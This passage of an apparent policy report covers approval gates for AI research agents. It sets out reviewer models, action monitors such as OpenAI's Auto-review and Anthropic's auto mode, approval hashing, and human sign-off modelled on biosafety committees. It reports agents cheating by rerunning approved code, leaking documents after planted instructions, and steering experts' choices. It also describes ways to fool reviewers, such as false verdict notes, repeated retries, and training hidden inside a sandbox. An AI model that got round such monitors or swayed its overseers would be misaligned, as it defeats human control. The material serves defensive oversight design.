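Other work suggests that both reviewers had difficult jobs. In the *SciCoQA* benchmark (2026), models list the discrepancies between a paper and its code. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a single model misses many of them, partly because it can take in only a limited amount of text. A system of several cooperating agents improved recall and precision by up to 22.8%. This required filtering out false alarms, because code is far more detailed than prose and a reviewer can mistake any unmentioned detail for a discrepancy. A reviewer at a gate needs a similar filter, such as the August study's requirement that a difference be material.

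Judging whether code is correct is harder still. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review 2,180 implementations each. Half were wrong because they rested on broken assumptions, and the other half were correct answers to the same requests. One way to score a reviewer is

J = (share of wrong code rejected) + (share of correct code accepted) − 1

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect review scores 1, none of the ten models scored above 0.15. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

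These reviewers had limited information, and unstated assumptions are especially hard to spot. Even so, the result suggests that it is better to ask a reviewer model narrow questions whose answers are in the files, such as whether the program loads a forbidden dataset, than to ask whether an experiment "looks right". A reviewer model's approval is also weak evidence that the experiment's result will be valid.

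Some systems compare the idea with the code only after the run. In *AIM*, a research system from Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), an auditor model discards results that are trivial, miss the task or come from reward hacking. If the only fault is that the code tested a different idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to match the code and keeps the result. This is a sensible way to save the findings of a Tier 0 experiment. For riskier work, the comparison comes too late because the run has already used the compute and produced the model, and rewriting the idea removes the record of what the agent had asked to do.

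### OpenAI's Auto-review

The reviewers in the August study read a whole method before it ran, whereas Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex, rules on single actions. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit permitted folders and run local commands. It has to ask for approval to do anything beyond that, such as contacting a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent then approves or denies the request in the user's place.

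In an illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

| Test set | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | Requests from OpenAI staff that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
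| Overeager actions | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security or irreversible operations | 90.3% recall |
| Prompt injection | Synthetic cases in which planted text steers the agent into running outside code, leaking secrets or uploading data | 99.3% recall |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole trajectories, which count as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in them | 96.1% recall |

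The approval rate mainly measures convenience, since it covers requests that people had already accepted. The prompt-injection figure depends on which attacks the test includes, and recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are also counted. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let those cases through mostly because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

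Tests on real misbehaviour are rarer and show worse results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar reviewer for the company's own coding agent. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A model can still do much better than an inattentive person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while the model blocked 89%.

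Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that their own testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. They also say not to rely on it against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

This last limit matters most for research, because harmful training can happen entirely inside the sandbox. An agent that already has a base model, training data and a GPU there could train a model organism of deception without making any request for Auto-review to check. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer does not run for actions that the sandbox already permits.

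An organisation can close much of this gap by keeping the training hardware outside the agent's sandbox. The agent then has to send each job to a separate launcher, which starts it only if the whole experiment has been approved. Reviewing single actions is still useful, because new requests may come up during an approved run. The agent might also be able to train a small model on the processor it uses for ordinary coding, but tight limits on compute inside the sandbox would restrict what it could train.

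### What an approval covers and when it ends

The launcher needs a reliable way to tell whether a job is the one the reviewers approved. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes using hashes this way for agents that manage cloud computing systems. A person approves one action, the system ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its exact inputs, and the approval expires so that nobody can reuse it for something else. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design works.

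For an experiment, the hash should cover the plan, the code, the run configuration, the data, the base model and the software environment. If the hash covers only the code, and the code reads its training data from a shared folder, someone could replace the files after approval without changing the hash. The same problem arises if the code downloads and runs another script. The reviewer should reject code that downloads a script to run unless the submission includes the script and the launcher can check its hash.

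Approvals also need an expiry date, because a safe plan can become unsafe before it runs. A website on the permitted list may change owners, or the project may use up its compute allowance on other runs.

Approval should also limit the number of runs. In the August study, approval stayed valid as long as the code did not change, and the most common form of cheating was to run unchanged code again. Repeated runs are often good science because they show how much of a result is luck. The plan should therefore state how many there will be, the approval should cover only that number, and the agent should have to report every result. OpenAI describes a strict version of this rule for people who overrule Auto-review. The override covers one retry of the exact action that was denied, and the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again if policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

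The gate should also limit how many times an agent's plans can be rejected. An agent should learn why its plan failed so that it can fix it, but with unlimited attempts it could keep changing the plan until the reviewer made a mistake. If a reviewer missed a particular flaw 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 27% after three attempts and 52% after seven. Auto-review stops Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's system hands over to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A gate for experiments can use a low limit, since an agent submits far fewer plans than commands.

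The reviewer will sometimes fail to answer. OpenAI treats timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove danger. At an approval gate, a timeout should leave the experiment waiting and should not count towards the limit on rejections.

### Choosing the reviewer model

An agent should not review its own work in the conversation where it did that work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) asked ten models to rate actions and pieces of code, and varied only whether the work appeared as the model's own earlier turn or in a new conversation. Models were more lenient when it appeared as their own earlier turn. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading planted instructions. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out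 of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, but starting a new conversation did. Telling the reviewer that the same model had written the work did not by itself bring the bias back. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test reviewers on fixed examples from other sources, where the bias is weak or absent. A model that reviews its own work may therefore do worse in use than in testing.

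A fresh copy may still share the agent's blind spots. In the August study, both the agents and the code reviewer were Claude Opus 4.8. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested adding a review by a different model, using 30 documents and programs written by a Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of that Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The experiment was small, and even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors.

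Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured this for 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 on average within a family and 0.53 across families. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share m of bad plans and that the correlation between their misses is r. The share that gets past both is then

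m² + r · m(1 − m)

Two reviewers that each miss 10% of problems would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, 5.8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.53, and 7.0% if the correlation were 0.67. Errors in reviewing experiments may be more or less correlated than errors about images. If the correlations are similar, a second reviewer is worth having, and choosing one from another model family helps a little more, but each further model soon adds little.

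The other option is a trusted model, but if it is weaker than the agent, it may review less well. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at understanding what the user wanted. In Song's experiment, a lightweight model from another developer did no better than a fresh copy of the model that had written the work. The reason to use a trusted model is that a strong reviewer might deliberately approve a harmful plan, a risk that ordinary accuracy tests do little to measure.

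For Tier 1, the best default reviewer is probably a strong model from another family in a fresh conversation. AI companies may not want to send unreleased code to a competitor, so they could run an open-weight model on their own machines or settle for a fresh copy of their own model. For Tiers 2 and 3, it makes sense to add a trusted model as a second reviewer and show any disagreement to the person who decides. Letting either model reject a plan outright would be simpler, but reviewers as strict as those in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* would then block a large share of good experiments.

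### What to hide from the reviewer

A reviewer model that can run the code and inspect the files can still be swayed by a misleading claim. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on judging whether an agent had completed its task. After each model gave its verdict, the researchers added one sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This false statement overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

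One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database as instructed, but still marked the work as failed because the note described it as incomplete. In two-thirds to three-quarters of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise found the right answer and then deferred to the note. Asking for more effort would not obviously help, because the Claude judges reversed themselves more often when they investigated longer.

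False claims of failure usually did more damage than false claims of success. The exception was a set of software repairs, where judges were more easily persuaded to pass bad work than to reject good work. Passing bad work is the more worrying error for a gate that reads code.

A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts cut one judge's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues treat this as an optimistic result because they wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect. A simpler remedy for a gate is not to show the judge earlier verdicts.

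The reviewer should therefore not see another reviewer's decision, a past approval of a similar run, or an agent's claim that someone has cleared the plan. It also should not see the provisional risk tier, since it could infer from a Tier 1 label that someone expects the experiment to be fairly safe. After a rejection, the revised plan should go to a new conversation with no record of the first decision, while a program counts the attempts.

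Agents' explanations can mislead a reviewer too. Anthropic's auto mode gives its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic found that including the omitted material made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. OpenAI's Auto-review does include the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning.

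Hiding too much from the reviewer causes other errors. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Factual context can help. After outside testers found weaknesses, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public, and the reviewer's miss rate on the testers' synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

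For experiments, the code reviewer should get the code, the data, the run configuration, the rules and a record of what people have authorised the project to do. That record must come from the organisation's own systems. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. The second reviewer needs the agent's plan, because its job is to compare the plan with the code, but it can work without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

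### Checking a run configuration

An ordinary program can check most settings in a run configuration because they have definite values, which leaves the reviewer model to assess whether the experiment needs those settings. The checklist below draws on the controls that Podala Narasimha recommends and adds items specific to experiments. The last column applies the checklist to plan B, the proposed test of a model's hacking skill on the open internet.

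| Setting | What to check | What plan B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Closed by default, with a short list of permitted addresses | Copies of websites on an isolated network; open access requires the board |
| Credentials | None that the method can do without | Throwaway accounts for the copied sites, and no company keys |
| Files and data | Access only to what the plan names | The test targets, with no internal code or customer data |
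| Software environment | Fixed by its hash | A fixed environment that contains only the listed security tools |
| Compute and spending | Hard limits that the agent cannot raise | Enough to run the model, and no training hardware |
| Sandbox lifetime | A new sandbox for each run, destroyed afterwards | No accounts or files left for later attempts |
| Instructions | The exact prompt, including its limits | A list of permitted targets, and permission to give up |
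| Safeguards | Every filter or monitor that the run turns off, and what replaces it | A named person who watches the test live |
| Stopping rules | Enforced by software outside the sandbox | An automatic stop if the model tries to reach any other address |
| Outputs | Where they go and who can open them | Attack code in restricted storage, and only scores shared |

Plan B fails on the first row. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI does not give its own coding agents unrestricted internet access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Podala Narasimha is stricter about sandboxes that run agent-written code, recommending that they normally have no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a proxy should inspect its traffic and someone should approve the connection.

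The rows also affect one another. Podala Narasimha draws on the idea that serious harm usually requires an agent to have three things at once: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate with or change things outside its environment. On the open internet, plan B would unavoidably have the untrusted content and the outside access. Company keys or internal code would add the sensitive access, so a board that approved the realistic version should insist on the credentials and files rows without exception.

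The reviewer model would report the failure on the network row and send the plan to the board. A version with isolated copies would need a review of its new configuration. To catch accidental connections, the launcher should try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox just before the model starts, and refuse to start the test if it gets a response.

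## Human sign-off on a single experiment

The isolated version of plan B, the proposed test of a model's hacking skill, belongs in Tier 2, so a named person has to sign off on it. By the time it reaches the signer, reviewer models have read the code and a program has checked the run configuration, so repeating those checks would add little. The signer has to decide whether the experiment should happen at all, which no checklist can settle.

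### What the signer decides

The signer mainly has to decide whether the answer is worth the risk and cost of getting it. If a high score on Plan B's test would make the company delay a release or tighten its security, the test is useful, and the signer can weigh that against the chance of something going wrong. If nobody can name a decision that depends on the score, the signer should refuse even a fairly safe version. The signer also has to think about harms that no rule mentions, and check that somebody who can stop the run will be at work while it happens.

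The signer should not belong to the team that wants the result, but needs to know the field well enough to disagree with the agent. In a small company, the only people with that knowledge may be on that team. A qualified person from a neighbouring team is usually a better choice than an independent manager who can't follow the code.

Few people could read all eight parts of a submission closely in one sitting, so the signer needs a short brief, with the full files available for checking. The organisation's own software should build the brief from the files, because a summary by the agent would reflect the agent's view of what matters. The brief should show every departure from the default settings, the exact instructions the model under test will receive, and where the data came from. Scientists ask for similar information. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026)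 reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists, several of whom check AI-generated answers against the original publications. Ai2 adds that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed.

There seems to be no published figure for how long a sign-off takes. A planning guess for a Tier 2 experiment is 45 to 90 minutes: ten for the purpose, twenty for the configuration and instructions, and the rest for the data, a sample of the code and writing down the reasons. An organisation should replace that guess with its own records once it has them. A two-minute approval of a long plan is a warning sign, but a slow approval doesn't prove careful review, since the signer may have spent some of that time away from the plan.

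### Four answers and a missed deadline

| Answer | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The signer would run the plan as it stands | The launcher starts exactly the version the signer read |
| Approve with conditions | The problem has a clear fix that software can enforce | The agent changes the files, the reviewer models read them again, and the signer confirms the changes |
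| Return | The signer can't yet judge the plan | The agent answers written questions, and nothing runs |
| Refuse | The risk outweighs the value, and no small change would fix that | The request ends unless a person reopens it |

A condition should change the run configuration wherever possible. "Take care with network access" gives the launcher nothing to enforce.

Returning a plan must be as easy as approving it, because people are less likely to admit that they don't know something when they are given a fluent answer. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions with the option of saying they didn't know. When the researchers supplied wrong AI suggestions, people used that option far less. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence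 nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped only slightly. Reviewing an experiment is very different from answering quiz-like questions, but a signer who half understands a well-written plan is similarly tempted to approve it rather than admit not understanding it.

If nobody answers in time, the experiment should keep waiting, because automatic approval after a deadline would let through the most unread plans when signers were busiest. The request should go to a named deputy after a few working hours and lapse after a week or so. Waiting slows research, so companies will want to cut it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. That figure covers much more than approvals, but it explains the pressure to remove them. Letting the agent do Tier 0 work while it waits would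 relieve some of that pressure.

Whether to require a second signer depends partly on how consistent one person is. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both rounds. The consistency of the overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. An individual's score out of ten would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person had changed their mind. The researchers were judging quality, and judgements of danger may be steadier, but the same signer could still plausibly approve a borderline plan one day and reject it another. The weight people gave to each criterion was stable, which is a reason to have signers answer specific written questions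 instead of giving an overall score.

One signer is enough for most Tier 2 plans. A second signer, like a second reviewer model, helps less than one might expect, because two people who read the same brief will probably miss many of the same problems. Each may also rely on the other to have read the code. Two signers make sense for closed tests of hacking skill and for plans involving small models with a harmful trait, provided that the second decides without seeing the first one's answer.

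### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the actual control over it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, restates their argument that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. A research agent is well placed to do so because it chose the experiment, wrote the plan and has more information about the code than anyone else.

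The same paper cites later work by Wouter Dessein, who found that delegation is efficient when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. A signer can therefore leave the learning rate to the agent and spend review time on decisions where the agent's aims might differ from the organisation's, such as extra permissions or the choice of what to measure.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much real authority experts keep when they work with an agent in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited specialists in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 61 analysts took part; 50 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The analysts had to assess a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to extend or end it.

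Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the analysts did not know this. The agent made an honest case for its side, could not distort the data, and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figure for each decision, from 92% on how to measure productivity down to 81% on which farms to include. Chance alone would produce 50%, so the influence is easier to see after a small calculation. Suppose that the agent's preference settles a share d of the decisions and that the analyst would have made the rest the same way regardless. The coin flip matches half of those anyway, so

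agreement = d + (1 − d)/2

With agreement at 86%, d is 72%, which is also the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report in percentage points.

Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, but their explanations often left out the agent. In the final questionnaire, 52% said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

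The effect on the final recommendation was weaker and less certain. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the other option. TecnoAndroid reports a one-sided p-value of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to analysts comparing their results with a fixed threshold for the rise in productivity. But the agent had already influenced the methods behind those results. In an exploratory analysis, its four preferences on method correctly predicted 82% of the extend-or-end recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An agent could similarly influence a signer who has a firm limit on risk if it chose how to measure the risk.

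The 86% is not an error rate, since both options were reasonable, and TecnoAndroid fairly points out that following a convincing argument is not the same as giving up one's independence. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong enough to measure. The analysts also worked alongside the agent, whereas a signer reads a finished proposal and may find it easier to keep some distance. The concern for a gate is that many analysts sincerely believed they had made the decision themselves, so asking signers whether they used their own judgement will not reveal much.

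In Anthropic's test of command approvals, people let most of the dangerous commands through. People tend to answer a command prompt more quickly than an experiment plan, so those signing off on experiments should catch more, but nobody has published figures to show it. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI monitors flag, and they quote an AI company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

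Expertise offers less protection against AI's influence than one might expect. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which manipulated house listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the estate agents largely denied it. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Six readers is a small group, and Requarth acknowledges that no study has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field.

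### What people keep for themselves

People still make many of the choices. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a 744-billion-parameter model for research and engineering, analyses 769 task records from 56 participants in the model's development, along with the agents' logs. Agents often proposed methods and made revisions, but people made most of the final decisions. In coding sessions that Anthropic studied, a classifier attributed to people about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

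This is useful evidence of who holds formal authority, but much weaker evidence of scrutiny. The analysts in the farm trial also made their own final choices, so a log of who chose would have listed every decision as theirs, including the large share that the coin flips settled. Records of how often people picked an option the agent had argued against, or changed a plan before approving it, would be better evidence of scrutiny. The Atria Dawn project made a good start by separating who proposed a method from who selected it.

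Stated preferences are even further removed from actual behavior. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants separated how much work an AI should do from who should have authority over consequential decisions. Their answers reflected trust, financial benefit and how much they valued taking part. The paper suggests letting users set their own approval checkpoints. Ai2's interviewees cared about accountability and transparency as well as correct answers. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

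These preferences can help an organisation decide which approvals to keep, and people may take more care over decisions they wanted to make. But someone who values control can still sign off without reading. Ai2's 17 interviewees came from a network built during earlier survey work, so they may not be typical of scientists.

Deferring to the agent may sometimes improve the work, too. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one, and that the median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. The analysts who worked alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Still, a signer who routinely overruled the agent to prove their independence could easily make experiments worse.

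### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Among the usual proposals for keeping a signer's judgement independent, the most relevant evidence is on asking for a prediction before the signer sees the agent's recommendation. That evidence is mixed. In the farm trial, analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The trial did not test requiring everyone to write down a prediction, which might make people hold their views more firmly, including wrong ones.

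The prediction is still useful because it leaves a record. If signers write down their expected answer before reading the recommendation, the organisation can count how often they change it afterwards, and in which direction. In the trial, the two switching rates differed by more than 50 percentage points. A similar gap among signers would suggest that the agent was deciding many of the cases, though some of those changes would be justified.

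Making the agent present an alternative it rejected is sensible but still needs testing. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose showing experts the arguments for both options. At an approval gate, however, the agent chooses the alternative and can choose a weak one. Requarth argues that people can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about the questions it raised. It would be better to have the signer name an alternative first, and then have a separate model make the best case for it.

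No published study seems to have tested rotating the people who approve AI experiments. Rotation might keep approvers from getting so used to one agent's plans that they skim them. But it also brings in people who know the project less well and so depend more on the agent's account, which is how real authority shifts to the agent. Rotating every few months among a small group who all know the field is probably a reasonable compromise.

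Caps on daily caseloads also lack direct evidence, but the arithmetic supports them. A reviewer who handles twenty requests in a seven-hour day has 21 minutes for each, less than half the time a Tier 2 plan probably needs. With a cap of five or six, the shortage of reviewer time shows up as a queue of waiting requests. A cap won't stop reviewers from deferring to the agent, though. The analysts in the trial spent about an hour on a single task and still followed the agent on most decisions.

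Warning signers to be careful has a poor record. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Participants who knew the praise was meaningless still rated themselves more highly than those who got neutral feedback. In a 2026 study, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views on social issues, and warnings beforehand made no difference. Written grounds for refusal look somewhat more promising, because the agent in the farm trial had less influence on the one decision tied to a fixed threshold. This evidence is only suggestive, since the researchers did not vary the threshold.

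### Plan B from request to decision

In this invented example, a request for sign-off on the isolated version of plan B arrives at 10:00 on Monday and goes to a security researcher from another team. The agent wants to test a new model on copies of 40 websites. The test is useful because the company will decide from the score whether the model may work on its internal code. For now, the software hides the agent's recommendation and the reviewer models' findings from the researcher.

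The signer predicts in writing that the model will probably break into about ten of the sites, and that the greatest danger is that it reaches something real. The signer also writes that they would refuse the experiment if it had a connection to any outside address or if nobody could watch the run. They would rather start with a few sites than all 40.

Reading the files takes about 40 minutes. The network is closed, and the instructions list the permitted targets and allow the model to give up. The signer then asks where the copied websites came from and opens three of them. One contains the names and addresses of real customers. The reviewer model had correctly confirmed that the run would read only the folders named in the plan. It could probably have found the customer records if it had been told to look inside the copies.

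At about 10:50 the software shows the signer the rest. The agent recommends testing all 40 sites that night, when computing time is easier to get, and rejects a smaller trial because that would delay the result by a day. The trusted model has objected that the person named as the live monitor finishes work at 18:00. The signer had missed this, and it is one of the written grounds for refusal, but it is easy to fix. The agent's case against a smaller trial is weak, since a day's delay would do little harm and five sites would be enough to reveal badly written instructions before they affected the other 35 runs.

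The signer approves the plan with conditions:

- The agent must replace the customer records with invented ones.
- The first run covers five sites and takes place between 10:00 and 16:00, with the monitor present.
- The other 35 sites need a new approval, after the signer has read the trajectories from the first five.
- The approval expires in seven days.

The agent makes the changes, and the launcher will no longer start the run outside those hours. Because the files have a new hash, the reviewer models read them again. The signer confirms the new version at 11:30 and records which points came from the trusted model. The request has taken the signer about 80 minutes. A second signer reads the plan that afternoon, without seeing the first signer's notes or decision, and also approves it. The five-site run can start on Tuesday morning. If the second signer had refused, the plan would have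 gone to the review board.

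## Review boards modelled on institutional biosafety committees

The review board decides every Tier 3 plan and any Tier 2 plan on which the two people signing off disagree. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are the obvious model for this board. American research institutions have used them for fifty years, and an AI company can learn at least as much from their failures as from their rules.

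### How a biosafety committee works

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create something dangerous. They discussed the risks at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and the NIH issued guidelines a year later. The encyclopedia entry *Institutional Biosafety Committees* traces IBCs to those guidelines, which made local committees responsible for approving nearly all NIH-sponsored work with recombinant DNA.

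A committee has at least five members, who together must be able to judge the risks to laboratory staff, the public and the environment. According to *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, at least two members must come from the local community and have no other tie to the institution. Some research also requires a specialist, such as a plant expert for certain plant experiments.

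The lead researcher makes the first risk assessment and proposes a containment level, from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) for the safest work to BSL-4 for the most dangerous pathogens. The committee then makes its own assessment. It considers the organism, the source of the genetic material and the planned procedures, and checks that the facilities and staff training are adequate.

Members can read plans and exchange comments by email, but they have to meet in person or by video to vote. The NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* explains that an email exchange would not produce proper minutes or let the public attend. Each institution sets its own quorum, often a simple majority, and the NIH recommends that at least one outside member be present.

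The current guidelines don't specify how long an approval lasts. In February 2026 the biosafety committee at the Veterans Affairs (VA) Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System discussed whether researchers should reapply every year. According to its *IBC Minutes* (2026), some members saw no need because applications rarely change and researchers submit an amendment when they do, but there was concern that the committee would lose track of high-risk studies. The committee settled on three years for most studies and one year for those that need screening for dual use, meaning research that someone could use to cause harm. An amendment needs a new application if it affects the study's status with the committee.

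Anyone can read about this decision because institutions must post the minutes of all IBC meetings held since 1 June 2025 and keep them online for at least five years. Institutions may remove trade secrets and security details, but not members' names. Publication also exposes mistakes, such as the nine votes in favour and ten abstentions that the Los Angeles minutes record for a meeting with nine voting members.

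### The August 2026 draft

On 19 August 2026 the NIH proposed a policy to replace the guidelines. The comparison below uses the full draft in the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) and the NIH's table of the main changes (2026).

| Area | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | All laboratory biohazards, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions, but not modified plants |
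| Delegated review | Not allowed | One member or a small group can approve listed types of low-risk work |
| Lowering containment | The NIH approves every case | The committee decides for moderate-risk organisms, and for dangerous ones once the NIH has approved the same reduction before |
| Length of approval | The committee chooses | Three years at most, then a completely new review |
| Incident reports | To the NIH within 30 days, or at once for certain exposures | Serious incidents to the NIH within about 24 hours, with a full report within 30 days |
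| Public access to incident reports | By freedom-of-information request | On the institution's website |
| Minutes | Format left to the institution | Compulsory template |

The draft has three categories of review. Both the NIH and the committee must approve the riskiest work, such as research on a newly discovered pathogen that has no recommended containment level. The full committee reviews dangerous known pathogens, most genetic modification, prions, and clinical trials of products that can replicate or spread. A single member or subgroup can approve, for example, work with well-understood cell lines and minor amendments to approved projects. They can refer doubtful cases to the full committee, which also hears about every delegated approval at its next meeting.

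This gives low-risk work less relief than it seems to. The draft drops the category that lets researchers start as soon as they notify the committee, so even the simplest experiments it covers need someone's approval first. An AI company should keep the option to start on notification for Tier 0.

The incident rules are stricter. Serious incidents include a possible laboratory infection, a release that could endanger the community, any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, and work done without the committee's approval, even if nobody gets hurt. The committee itself handles animal bites and similar incidents in lower-level laboratories. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. The NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless the event had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

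According to an NIH meeting summary (2026), participants from the University of Chicago's committee said it would help if institutions could lower containment without asking the NIH, but acknowledged that resources and expertise vary. The draft includes part of what they asked for.

The comment period closed on 19 October, and the NIH had not published a final policy by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the current guidelines will apply well into 2027.

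### A board outside the institution

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that could become dangerous can still get funding, but a new independent board must review it first.

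Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. If it might, they assess its risks and benefits with a local review group of at least five experts. If a federal agency wants to fund the project, the researchers and the local group send the board a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The board has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases, and the agency then decides. Researchers whose work turns out to be dangerous must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours.

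The board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no such concern. If it audited a quarter at random and always recognised a false statement, an institution that made four false statements would have about a 68% chance of being caught. A board for AI experiments should likewise check a sample of the plans that were never sent to it, because it most needs to see dangerous plans that were put in the wrong tier.

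The new board will include specialists in microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, none of whom may have a conflict of interest. It is independent of the laboratories but not of the government, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up. Those agencies can also ignore its advice. The U.S. *Senate Report 118-264* describes a stronger alternative, the proposed Risky Research Review Act. The Act's nine-member board would include eight experts from outside government, and its decisions would bind the agencies.

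Scientists gave the July policy mixed reviews. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared its vague wording would complicate the rules. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and experts could easily disagree about which outcomes qualify.

The timetable has caused trouble too. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) notes that agencies had 90 days, until October, to create the board. By early December, it seems no one had publicly announced that it existed. The NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page lists potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects as paused until the agency sets its own requirements. An AI company should appoint its board before it requires the board's approval, or staff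 will soon look for exceptions.

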